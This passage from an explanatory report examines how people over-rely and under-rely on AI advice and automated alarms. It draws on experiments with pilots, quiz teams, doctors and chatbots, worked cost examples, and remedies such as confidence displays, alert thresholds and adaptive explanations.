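In both Botzer's and Ugarov's experiments, participants' main difficulty was combining the costs with the odds. The experimenters had told them what each error would cost, so their mistakes did not come from missing cost information. Botzer's students who were given predictive values had the relevant probabilities worked out for them at each setting, but still neglected the costs. Most of Ugarov's participants could compare one risk with one price, but had trouble when they also had to work out how often each kind of error would occur.

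People in Marcoccia's experiments greatly overestimated their accuracy when they had AI advice. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants with money at stake rated theirs at 74 out of 100 when AI was available, but got only 17% of answers right. If those ratings are read as probabilities, participants who believed them were right to answer, because the threshold for answering was 50%. Without AI, their confidence averaged 38 and they got 33% right, so they judged their accuracy much better. But they still answered about four questions in five, which suggests that they also gave too little weight to the penalty.

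The doctors may not be making either mistake. A radiologist who accepts a doubtful warning for fear of a lawsuit may know the odds and weigh them correctly, but use the costs to the radiologist instead of the costs to the patient. Teaching the radiologist more about the AI's accuracy would not remove this conflict of interest, although telling jurors about the AI's accuracy might.

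## How often do people err in each direction, and what does it cost?

### When a poor aid is worse than none

Much of the early evidence on what imperfect machines cost their users comes from diagnostic aids, such as alarms that warn of a failing engine. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, pooled 35 data points from 20 studies. Each point compared people who had an aid of known reliability with people who did the same task without one. Wickens and Dixon plotted the gain or loss in performance against the aid's reliability and fitted a straight line. The line crossed zero at about 70%, so on average an aid that was right less often than that left people worse off than no aid at all. (Yu and colleagues' 70% was the accuracy at which trust stopped falling and began to rise.)

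This loss is puzzling, because someone who ignored a bad aid should do as well as someone who never had one. The simulated drone flights that Wickens and colleagues ran suggest how it arises. Student pilots had to notice failures on a set of gauges while they did other work. When the other work was light, all the groups caught every failure, and those with an aid responded faster. When it was heavy, poor aids did serious damage:

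| Aid | Failures detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 seconds |
| Always right | 100% | 4.8 seconds |
| 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 seconds |
| 60% reliable, mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 seconds |

Each failure lasted only 30 seconds. Pilots whose aid gave many false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, then apparently spent several more checking whether it was true. They distrusted the alarms too much to act on them quickly, yet they detected fewer failures than pilots who had no aid. People may therefore rely too little on a poor aid and still become worse at doing the job themselves. With only about ten pilots in each group and ten failures per pilot, the percentages are rough.

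People may keep using poor aids because they have other things to do. Wickens and Dixon found that an aid's reliability affected performance more when people were busy, which suggests that busy people rely on an aid to save their attention. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a University of Michigan dissertation, describes participants who gave up some accuracy in spotting threats to attend more closely to a tracking task. That trade makes sense if the tracking task matters more. In the drone flights, pilots seem to have gained nothing from it. When work was light, pilots without an aid spotted 89% of targets on the ground, while those with the two poor aids spotted 75% and 61%, although these differences could be due to chance.

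The 70% figure is an average over many tasks, so designers should not treat it as a general minimum. Someone who catches 92% of failures unaided needs a much better aid than someone who catches half.

Schuler's later meta-analysis examined how people's behaviour, rather than their performance, varies with an aid's reliability. If the slopes are read as percentages, people follow alarms without checking about 7 points less often, and check about 5 points more often, when the share of alarms that are true falls by 10 points. When the share of silences that are correct falls by 10 points, they rely on silence about 9 points less often and check about 9 points more often. People therefore adjust in the right direction, but gradually. A person with a fixed threshold would switch abruptly from following alarms to ignoring them, although a group of people with different fixed thresholds would produce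 a gradual slope.

### Counting the two errors

To tell whether advice changed an answer for better or worse, researchers need to know what the person would have said without it. Most experiments therefore ask for a first answer, show the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this sequence. A widely used method counts four outcomes:

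| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on oneself |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |

The over-reliance rate is the share of correct first answers that people give up after wrong advice. The under-reliance rate is the share of wrong first answers that they keep despite correct advice.

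In the other four combinations, the person's first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that researchers cannot infer reliance in these cases, because the person may have kept their own answer regardless of the advice. A health worker who was unsure of a wrong answer might have telephoned a colleague if the chatbot had not agreed with her, but the method does not record this harm as over-reliance.

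An older method counts every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person's first answer was. The same behaviour can look very different depending on the method. Suppose a health worker gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right on her own, a chatbot gets 850 right, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 360 questions. She is right on 105 of these and the chatbot is right on 255. Both are wrong on another 45. After seeing the chatbot's answers, she gives up 30 of her 105 right answers and keeps 51 of her 255 wrong ones.

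| Method | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the first answer | 30 of 105 (29%) | 51 of 255 (20%) |
| Ignores the first answer | 75 of 150 (50%) | 51 of 850 (6%) |

Over-reliance has the higher rate by either method, but she lost 51 right answers by rejecting good advice and only 30 by accepting bad advice.

### Quiz teams with AI partners

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded both errors among 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams. For each question, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then decided on a final answer. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped, sticking with a wrong answer when they could have adopted a right one. They abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of cases.

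The under-reliance rate is a share of 998 cases and the over-reliance rate is a share of 666, so teams made about 39 errors of under-reliance and 11 of over-reliance. These counts are approximate because the paper defines the two groups of cases in more than one way, and together the groups exceed the 1,440 answers it reports.

Each answer was worth ten points, so the teams lost about 390 points in all to under-reliance and about 110 to over-reliance. Neither percentage measures how much harm each error does, and in another setting the balance could be reversed. Over-reliance would do more harm overall if abandoning a right answer were more than about three and a half times as harmful as missing a chance to be helped. If it were nine times as harmful, the 11 errors would do as much harm as 99 missed chances, far more than the 39 that occurred.

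Teams also did badly in some situations, despite the low overall rates. In 604 of the 666 cases where a team's first answer was right, at least one AI system agreed with it, so the team had little reason to change its mind. When neither system agreed, teams gave up their right answer 12.9% of the time (8 of 62). In 31 other cases, the team's first answer was wrong and one AI system repeated the mistake while the other had the right answer. Teams missed the right answer in 20 of these (64.5%), about half of all their missed chances. Teams missed 16.9% of chances when they were confident of their first answer, but only 1.1% when they were unsure.

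In another part of the game, the AI systems could answer on their own, and a wrong answer could lose the team five points and bar it from the question. Teams could silence an unreliable AI partner for the rest of the game, and eight of the nine gained points by doing so. Compared with the best possible moment, 73% of these decisions came too late because of misplaced trust, and 18% came too early because of misplaced distrust. The early decisions missed the best moment by more, coming almost ten questions too soon in a game of 20.

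### Different tasks, different errors

The balance also varies between laboratory tasks. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, rejecting right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore accepted wrong advice in 15.3% of all trials.

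Participants accepted about 61% of the wrong advice and rejected only about 28% of the right advice. In total, though, they rejected right advice more times than they accepted wrong advice, because the AI gave three times as much right advice as wrong. Assuming they answered correctly whenever they overrode wrong advice, they got about 64% of the answers right. They would have got 75% right by always following the AI.

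The pattern of an AI system's errors matters as well as their number. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to use two diagnostic tools to decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. One tool was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained on *unbalanced classes*, with far more cases of dengue than of the other diseases, so it diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers chose examples so that each tool was right exactly half the time.

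| | Balanced tool | Unbalanced tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Gave up a right answer after wrong advice** | 42% | 25% |
| **Kept a wrong answer despite right advice** | 45% | 88% |

The unbalanced tool made participants more likely to reject wrong advice, but they also rejected nearly all the right advice they needed. If each situation arose 100 times, they would make 87 errors with the balanced tool and 113 with the unbalanced one. A designer who measured only over-reliance would conclude that the unbalanced tool was safer.

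Some of this distrust was reasonable, because the tool kept diagnosing dengue and participants knew that the disease was very rare in Europe. The experiment still counted rejecting the diagnosis as an error whenever the imaginary patient did have dengue. But rejecting the advice did not fully protect participants from its influence. As the trials went on, they chose dengue more often with the unbalanced tool, even in their first answers.

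Being able to check an answer doesn't prevent these errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right on three. They could also search the web, and 82 consulted ordinary websites on all six questions, while 63 did so on none. Whether people checked depended far more on the person than on the question, and visiting more of these websites did not make a right answer more likely. The researchers had chosen questions with misleading search results, so checking may work better on other questions.

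People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Over all six questions, the two effects roughly cancelled out. If the chatbot had been right nine times in ten, the same trust would have helped far more often than it hurt.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Trusting AI too much or too little reduces the performance of a person working with it, and one way to measure the combined effect of these errors is to compare the pair with each partner working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of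 the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), pairing people with AI reduced performance when they made decisions but improved it when they created content. The pair usually did better than either partner alone when the person was better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Those experiments came from 2020 to 2023, and most of them tested older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI. Its October 2026 results cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again scored higher than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but lower than the better partner, whether person or AI, working alone, by 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen pair would beat a randomly chosen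 result from the better partner about 40% of the time.

The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The results also varied widely between studies. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, so the average loss may reflect experiments in which both answer the same question more than it reflects how people usually work with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies behind the 2024 result and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right.

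Two recent studies found that pairs did better. The quiz teams were right on 42.8% of their first answers and 81.7% of their final ones, while an AI partner picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Even someone who always knew which of the two AI systems to pick would have scored only 77.6%. However, Gor and colleagues had commissioned questions on which people and AI have different strengths. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI. They gained even from a model that scored below the typical person. In a second dataset, where the AI gave only one-way advice, pairs gained nothing on questions the AI got wrong.

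A person and an AI working together can outperform the AI alone only if the person corrects more of the AI's errors than they introduce, and can outperform the person alone only if the AI corrects more of the person's errors than it introduces. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) bases a formal model on these two kinds of correction and reports a "dominance trap" with high-performing AI in an analysis of seven clinical datasets.

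The stronger an AI system is, the harder it is for a person and the system together to do better than either would alone. Suppose a doctor corrects two-thirds of a system's errors and overrules 4% of its right answers. If the system is right on 75 of 100 cases, the doctor corrects about 17 errors and introduces three, so together they get 89 right, 14 more than the system alone. If the system is right on 97, the doctor, working at the same rates, corrects two of the three errors and introduces about four, so together they get 95 right, two fewer than the system alone.

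### Counting the same evidence twice

A person and an AI system often base their answers on some of the same evidence. If the person treats the AI's advice as an independent opinion, they count the shared evidence twice, an error researchers call *correlation neglect*. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when this error makes advice harmful.

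Suppose a worker has five equally strong clues about a yes-or-no question, three pointing to "no" and two to "yes". A weak AI system has only the same two "yes" clues, so it recommends "yes". If the worker adds the AI's clues to her own, she counts those two twice, gets four for "yes" and three for "no", and switches to the less likely answer. If she trusts the AI less and gives its evidence only a quarter of its full weight, the double-counting is too small to change her answer, because the count is 2.5 for "yes" and 3 for "no".

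Now suppose a stronger system has nine clues that are all new to her, six for "yes" and three for "no". Her clues and the system's together favour "yes" by eight to six. If she gives the system's clues full weight, she switches to "yes", as she should. If she gives them a quarter of that weight, she counts 3.5 for "yes" and 3.75 for "no", so she wrongly keeps her answer.

In the model by Kong and colleagues, the outcome depends on how capable the AI is, how much of its evidence the person already has, and how much weight the person gives the AI. If the person ignores the overlap in evidence, there are three possible outcomes: the person would do better alone (*impairment*), the two do best together (*complementarity*), or the AI would do better alone (*automation*). Impairment occurs when the AI is weak and the person already has most of its evidence, and greater trust widens the range of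 conditions under which this happens. Greater trust also lets the pair keep outperforming the AI alone up to a higher level of AI capability.

The model's formula for accuracy can be used to compare the two dangers. In this example, the worker is right 76% of the time alone and ignores any overlap:

| | AI alone | Pair, AI at full weight | Pair, AI at quarter weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak AI, 90% of its evidence already known to the worker** | 65.1% | 75.1% | 76.0% |
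| **Strong AI, 10% of its evidence already known to the worker** | 89.0% | 90.6% | 85.8% |

People lose about one percentage point by trusting the weak AI fully and nearly five by trusting the strong AI too little. Low trust protects only against the smaller loss.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, a set of experiments in which people answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing advice from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The advice raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, but people gave it only about a quarter of the weight they should have, according to Kong and colleagues' model. People advised by GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, people adopted its answer about 70% of the time. In a simulation, choosing whichever answer was more likely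 to be correct meant adopting GPT-4o's about 92% of the time, and it raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

The same rule would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with Llama, which was about as accurate alone (78.7%) as with a person (79.5%). The rule used only the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on each question, while people could also read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. With this weaker model, people's judgment of the answers helped accuracy more than better calibration would have.

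ChatBench supports the part of the theory about distrust better than the part about double-counting. The AI systems' evidence overlapped with people's own by only an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so people had little to count twice. The data also ruled out the extreme case in which people ignore the overlap completely. The impairment region therefore remains mostly a prediction.

Other experiments suggest that people read too much into agreement. Some of Mishra and colleagues' participants saw two assessments of each car, one based on its photographs and one on its specifications. They followed the AI's overall advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time either way. The quiz teams that kept a wrong answer because one AI system repeated it may have made a similar mistake.

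### How better machines change the costlier mistake

As a machine improves, people have fewer wrong outputs to accept and more right ones to reject. Suppose a person is right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent of the machine's:

| Machine's accuracy | Questions only the person gets right | Questions only the machine gets right | Cost ratio at which both mistakes lose the same |
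|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 320 | 120 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 160 | 160 | 1 |
| 95% | 40 | 190 | 4.8 |
| 99% | 8 | 198 | 25 |

Someone who always follows the machine loses the answers in the second column, and someone who never follows it loses those in the third. The last column shows how many times worse accepting a wrong answer must be than rejecting a right one for the two policies to do equal harm. With the 60% machine, always following does more harm than never following, even if rejecting a right answer is twice as bad as accepting a wrong one. With the 99% machine, never following does more harm unless accepting a wrong answer is more than 25 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

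This helps to explain why older research on alarms focused on the danger of poor aids, while several newer experiments find larger losses from ignoring good advice. The best current models are much better than the AI systems in those experiments, so people probably now lose more by rejecting AI advice on similar tasks. The losses may not have grown on every task, because people also give better machines harder work, on which the machines may still be right only 60% of the time.

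Better machines also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose people notice 60% of the errors of a machine that is right 95% of the time, but only 10% of the errors of one that is right 99% of the time, because they have almost stopped looking. Out of 1,000 outputs, 20 errors get through with the first machine and nine with the second. The second machine is safer if all errors do equal harm. But if its uncaught errors do three times as much harm on average as the first machine's, as they might if people no longer catch the worst ones in time, the nine errors do more harm than the 20.

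## What helps people put the threshold in the right place?

Suppose a health worker and a chatbot disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the chatbot is right on 60 of them. She accepts 70% of its answers but cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Her clinic could warn her that the chatbot makes mistakes, or it could help her see which answers are doubtful:

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total errors |
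|---|---|---|---|
| **No remedy: accepts 70% of all answers** | 28 | 18 | 46 |
| **Warning: accepts 50% of all answers** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Help with doubtful answers: accepts 80% of right ones and 30% of wrong ones** | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The warning prevents 8 errors of over-reliance but adds 12 of under-reliance. Praising the chatbot would do the reverse. A remedy that only raises or lowers trust reduces one kind of error but increases the other, because it changes how she treats right and wrong answers alike. This can still be worthwhile. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the warning reduces her total loss from 270 to 210, while help with doubtful answers reduces it to 120.

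### Correcting the estimate of competence

One remedy is to tell people how often the machine is right. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust more than the confidence it showed in each prediction. Yet people who know a machine's accuracy may still use it badly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants heard that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time, and explanations did not help. If the system did as well on these questions as it had before, they would have done far better by copying it. The experiment was small, with about 27 participants, judging by its statistics.

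*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) combined stated accuracy with training that included failures. In four experiments, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm that flagged containers of faulty product. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers but also flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied how common faults were, so that alarms were right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

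Everyone practised on 100 containers, and a buzzer sounded after each wrong decision. By the end, most participants could estimate the alarm's hits, misses and false alarms quite accurately. The researchers then showed them the true figures. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so participants who could not check the alarms should have answered all of them if most were true and none if most were false.

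In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time, 16 of 21 participants answered nearly all of them. When alarms were right half the time or less, 16 of 35 participants ignored nearly all of them, another 16 answered only some, and three answered nearly all. If only 30% of alarms are true, answering a random selection earns fewer points than ignoring them all. Many participants therefore estimated the alarm's competence well but still did not act well on that estimate.

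In the second experiment, participants could open an image that always showed a container's true condition. They now ignored very few alarms, even when 90% were false, and checked most of them. The group with the least reliable alarms made the right decision on 98% of them. These participants knew no more about the alarm's overall record than those in the first experiment, but the image let them tell true alarms from false ones.

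Each check took about eight seconds away from participants' other task, ordering chemicals. In the three groups whose alarms were right half the time or less, participants completed about 61 orders per session, compared with 75 in the first experiment. At 1.5 points an order, that was a loss of 21 points. The group with 90% false alarms had only about four true alarms per session, and answering one instead of ignoring it was worth four points, so checking could gain them only about 16. They probably checked more than was worthwhile, although in a real plant a missed fault would often do far more harm than the time lost to a check.

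The third experiment nearly doubled the time a check took, with little effect. The fourth added another task, and the cry-wolf effect partly returned. When 90% of alarms were false, participants ignored most of them. Being able to check alarms therefore seems to help most when people have time to do so.

### Showing how sure the machine is

Showing the machine's confidence in each output could help people tell right outputs from wrong ones without a separate check. This works only if the machine's confidence is higher when it is right and people can use the information.

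Language models partly meet the first condition. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured three models' confidence from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. If one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model would be more confident in the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the model's usual explanation would be more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

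The usual wording of a language model's answers hides the model's uncertainty. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people take statements without hedges as confident. The raters whose preferences help train language models also tend to prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not the answers are right.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". In the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging whether its answers were correct. But they did not answer the questions any better themselves. Most lacked specialist knowledge, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did little to help them find a better one. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's own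 answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

Confidence displays can also mislead. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people a language model's answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw no confidence information, while others saw one confidence score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on the lowest-confidence words. None of the displays made participants more accurate.

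The highlighting increased agreement with right answers from 83% to 89% and with wrong answers from 52% to 57%. It therefore seems to have raised trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Scores for each step did not change agreement, but they made people check less. Participants opened links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants felt able to judge the answer from the display alone. That is risky, because language models are often highly confident in wrong answers.

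People can learn to correct for an overconfident machine if they find out when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people used an AI system's stated confidence to judge whether each of its 50 answers was right, and learned the truth after each judgment. One group had an overconfident system, whose answers were more likely to be wrong than right unless its stated confidence was above 75%. At first, this group accepted 62% of the system's wrong answers. In the last ten trials, they accepted only 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones.

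In another group, whose system was right more often when it reported lower confidence, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. The other groups had an easier task than most real ones, because the system's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly and feedback was immediate. A health worker who finds out months later that a chatbot was wrong, or never finds out, has much less chance to adjust.

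Accurate confidence scores may also need adjusting for how people read them. Nizri and colleagues showed people a model's forecasts of rain or loan repayment and asked whether they would cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan. Accurate forecasts alone did not bring people's decisions closely into line with the probabilities. Exaggerating the probabilities helped more, because people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are. According to the formula the researchers used, people treat a stated 90% as about 79%.

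This correction will mislead users who take the numbers literally, and users who learn from experience that the numbers are too high will stop believing them. Participants rated their trust in the model about the same whichever forecasts they saw, so a designer who asked only about trust would have missed the effect on their decisions.

Evidence that users can inspect may be more useful than a score. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

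### Changing the standard itself

For simple yes-or-no questions, the right threshold is the person's own accuracy, so people who learn how often they answer correctly can set a better one. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites work by Ma and colleagues in which people who judged their own ability more accurately relied on AI more rationally and got better results with it.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people's odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence in their own answer. One more point of confidence would therefore lower a 70% chance of adopting the AI's answer to about 58%. Relying on confidence in this way is sensible only if more confident people are also more often right. Urging everyone to be modest would help people who overrate themselves but harm those who have good reason to be confident.

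Telling people what each error costs may not be enough, since the students who adjusted Botzer's alarm knew the costs and made little use of them. An organisation can instead set the standard for its staff. Manzey and colleagues recommend binding orders to answer every alarm where nobody can check an alarm and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Pilots generally have such orders for TCAS.

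Manzey and colleagues also suggest automating the response when more than half of the alarms are true and nobody can check them, because people would answer nearly all of them anyway. This is reasonable if the two errors cost about the same. But if needlessly shutting down a plant cost ten times as much as missing a fault, the threshold would be about 91%, and automatically obeying an alarm that was right 60% of the time would be a mistake. A rule makes everyone use the same threshold, which helps only if whoever wrote it got the costs right.

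### Adjusting the machine to its users

Designers can also change when the machine raises an alarm. They often choose the setting that would be best if the alarm worked alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed mathematically that this need not be the best setting for the alarm and a person together. They modeled the two as imperfect detectors with partly overlapping information, where the alarm alerts the person, who then examines the evidence and decides. How well the pair performs depends heavily on how the person monitors the system, so the best setting depends on how busy that person is.

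Suppose the dairy can choose between two alarms, with one underheated batch in 1,000 and the same losses as before (€990 for a miss and €10 for a needless response). A sensitive alarm catches 99% of underheated batches and flags 1% of good ones. A less sensitive one catches 90% and flags 0.2%. The losses per 100,000 batches depend on how many alarms the operators answer:

| | Sensitive alarm | Less sensitive alarm |
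|---|---|---|
| **Share of alarms that are false** | 91% | 69% |
| **Loss if operators answer every alarm** | €11,000 | €11,900 |
| **Loss if they answer 60% of the sensitive alarm's warnings and 95% of the other's** | €46,200 | €16,300 |

The sensitive alarm is slightly better if operators always obey it, but much worse if its false alarms make them ignore four warnings in ten. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods showed that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

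*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applied the same idea to weather warnings. When protection costs little, warning people is worthwhile on cost alone even if severe weather is unlikely, but the false alarms may then keep people from responding to warnings (the cry-wolf effect).

Roulston and Smith first assumed that the share of people who heed warnings equals the probability at which forecasters issue them, so if forecasters warn at 10%, only 10% of people respond. If every forecast probability is also equally common and protection costs almost nothing, warning at probability t prevents a share t(1 − t²) of the expected losses. Warning at 10% prevents about 10% of the losses. The best value of t is 1/√3, or about 58%, which prevents about 38%. This is close to the 60% that the UK's Met Office was using for its early warnings of severe weather.

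The benefit of a higher warning threshold varies greatly. In Roulston and Smith's more general model, it reduced average costs by more than half when protection was very cheap, confident forecasts were common and people were only slightly put off by false alarms. When confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, the reduction was less than 5%. People's response to false alarms is an assumption of the model and was not measured. With a higher threshold, people who would have heeded every warning also miss some useful ones. Roulston and Smith point out that forecasters can instead publish probabilities and let each user apply their own threshold.

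The best threshold may also differ from user to user. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, asked 47 people to correct texts with a simulated spell-checker. One version flagged more of the misspelled words than the other, but also more of the correct ones. For texts of the same difficulty, both versions made the same total number of errors.

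On easy texts, better editors left about 30% fewer errors with the sensitive version, while weaker editors did better with the less sensitive one. On difficult texts, weaker editors did better with the sensitive version, and the setting made almost no difference to better editors. Designers could not safely have guessed this pattern, because a sensitive alarm might help beginners by catching what they miss or harm them because they cannot recognise its false alarms. Gadala and colleagues therefore recommend testing each tool on its actual users and tasks.

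Letting users choose for themselves may not solve the problem. The 35 participants who preferred one version picked the one that had suited them better no more often than chance would predict. The differences between users also need confirmation, because some were statistically reliable only with one way of measuring ability or counting errors.

### Stepping in at the moment of decision

A machine could also adapt its help to how much the user trusts it at that moment. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions. Participants answered each of 30 problems before and after seeing a simulated AI's answer and confidence. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

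Trust affected both kinds of error. When a diagnosis conflicted with their own, doctors accepted 26% of the wrong ones if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of the correct ones if their trust was low, compared with 40% if it was higher.

When a participant's trust was 4 or lower, the adaptive version added an explanation supporting the AI's answer. When it was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. Supporting explanations reduced under-reliance when trust was low by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI system. Reasons for doubt reduced over-reliance when trust was high by 10% to 23%. In both cases the sum of the two error rates also fell, so the drop in one error was larger than any rise in the other. Perhaps people could judge the explanations, and were persuaded by them more often when the AI was right.

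Showing supporting explanations every time was less effective and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw many misleading explanations stopped trusting the explanations. A forced ten-second pause reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

The adaptive approach also worked with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in a test with 60 members of the public:

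| | Ordinary help | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers rejected when trust was low** | 65% | 44% |
| **Wrong answers accepted when trust was high** | 56% | 42% |
| **Final answers that were right when trust was low or high** | 58% | 68% |

These figures cover only questions on which the person and the model initially disagreed. The groups were small, and people whose trust was often very low or very high contributed more data than others.

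Outside the laboratory, few users will rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the AI's record and other features of the interaction, but none of their methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust. A company could also misuse such estimates by giving hesitant users persuasive arguments for whatever its product recommends.

A more basic limitation is that the system responds to how high trust is without checking whether it is justified. Suppose a doctor who is right 75% of the time rates their trust in an AI at 9, and the AI is right 97% of the time. That trust is justified, but the system would still give the doctor reasons to doubt nearly every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems compare the user's trust with the AI's competence before stepping in.
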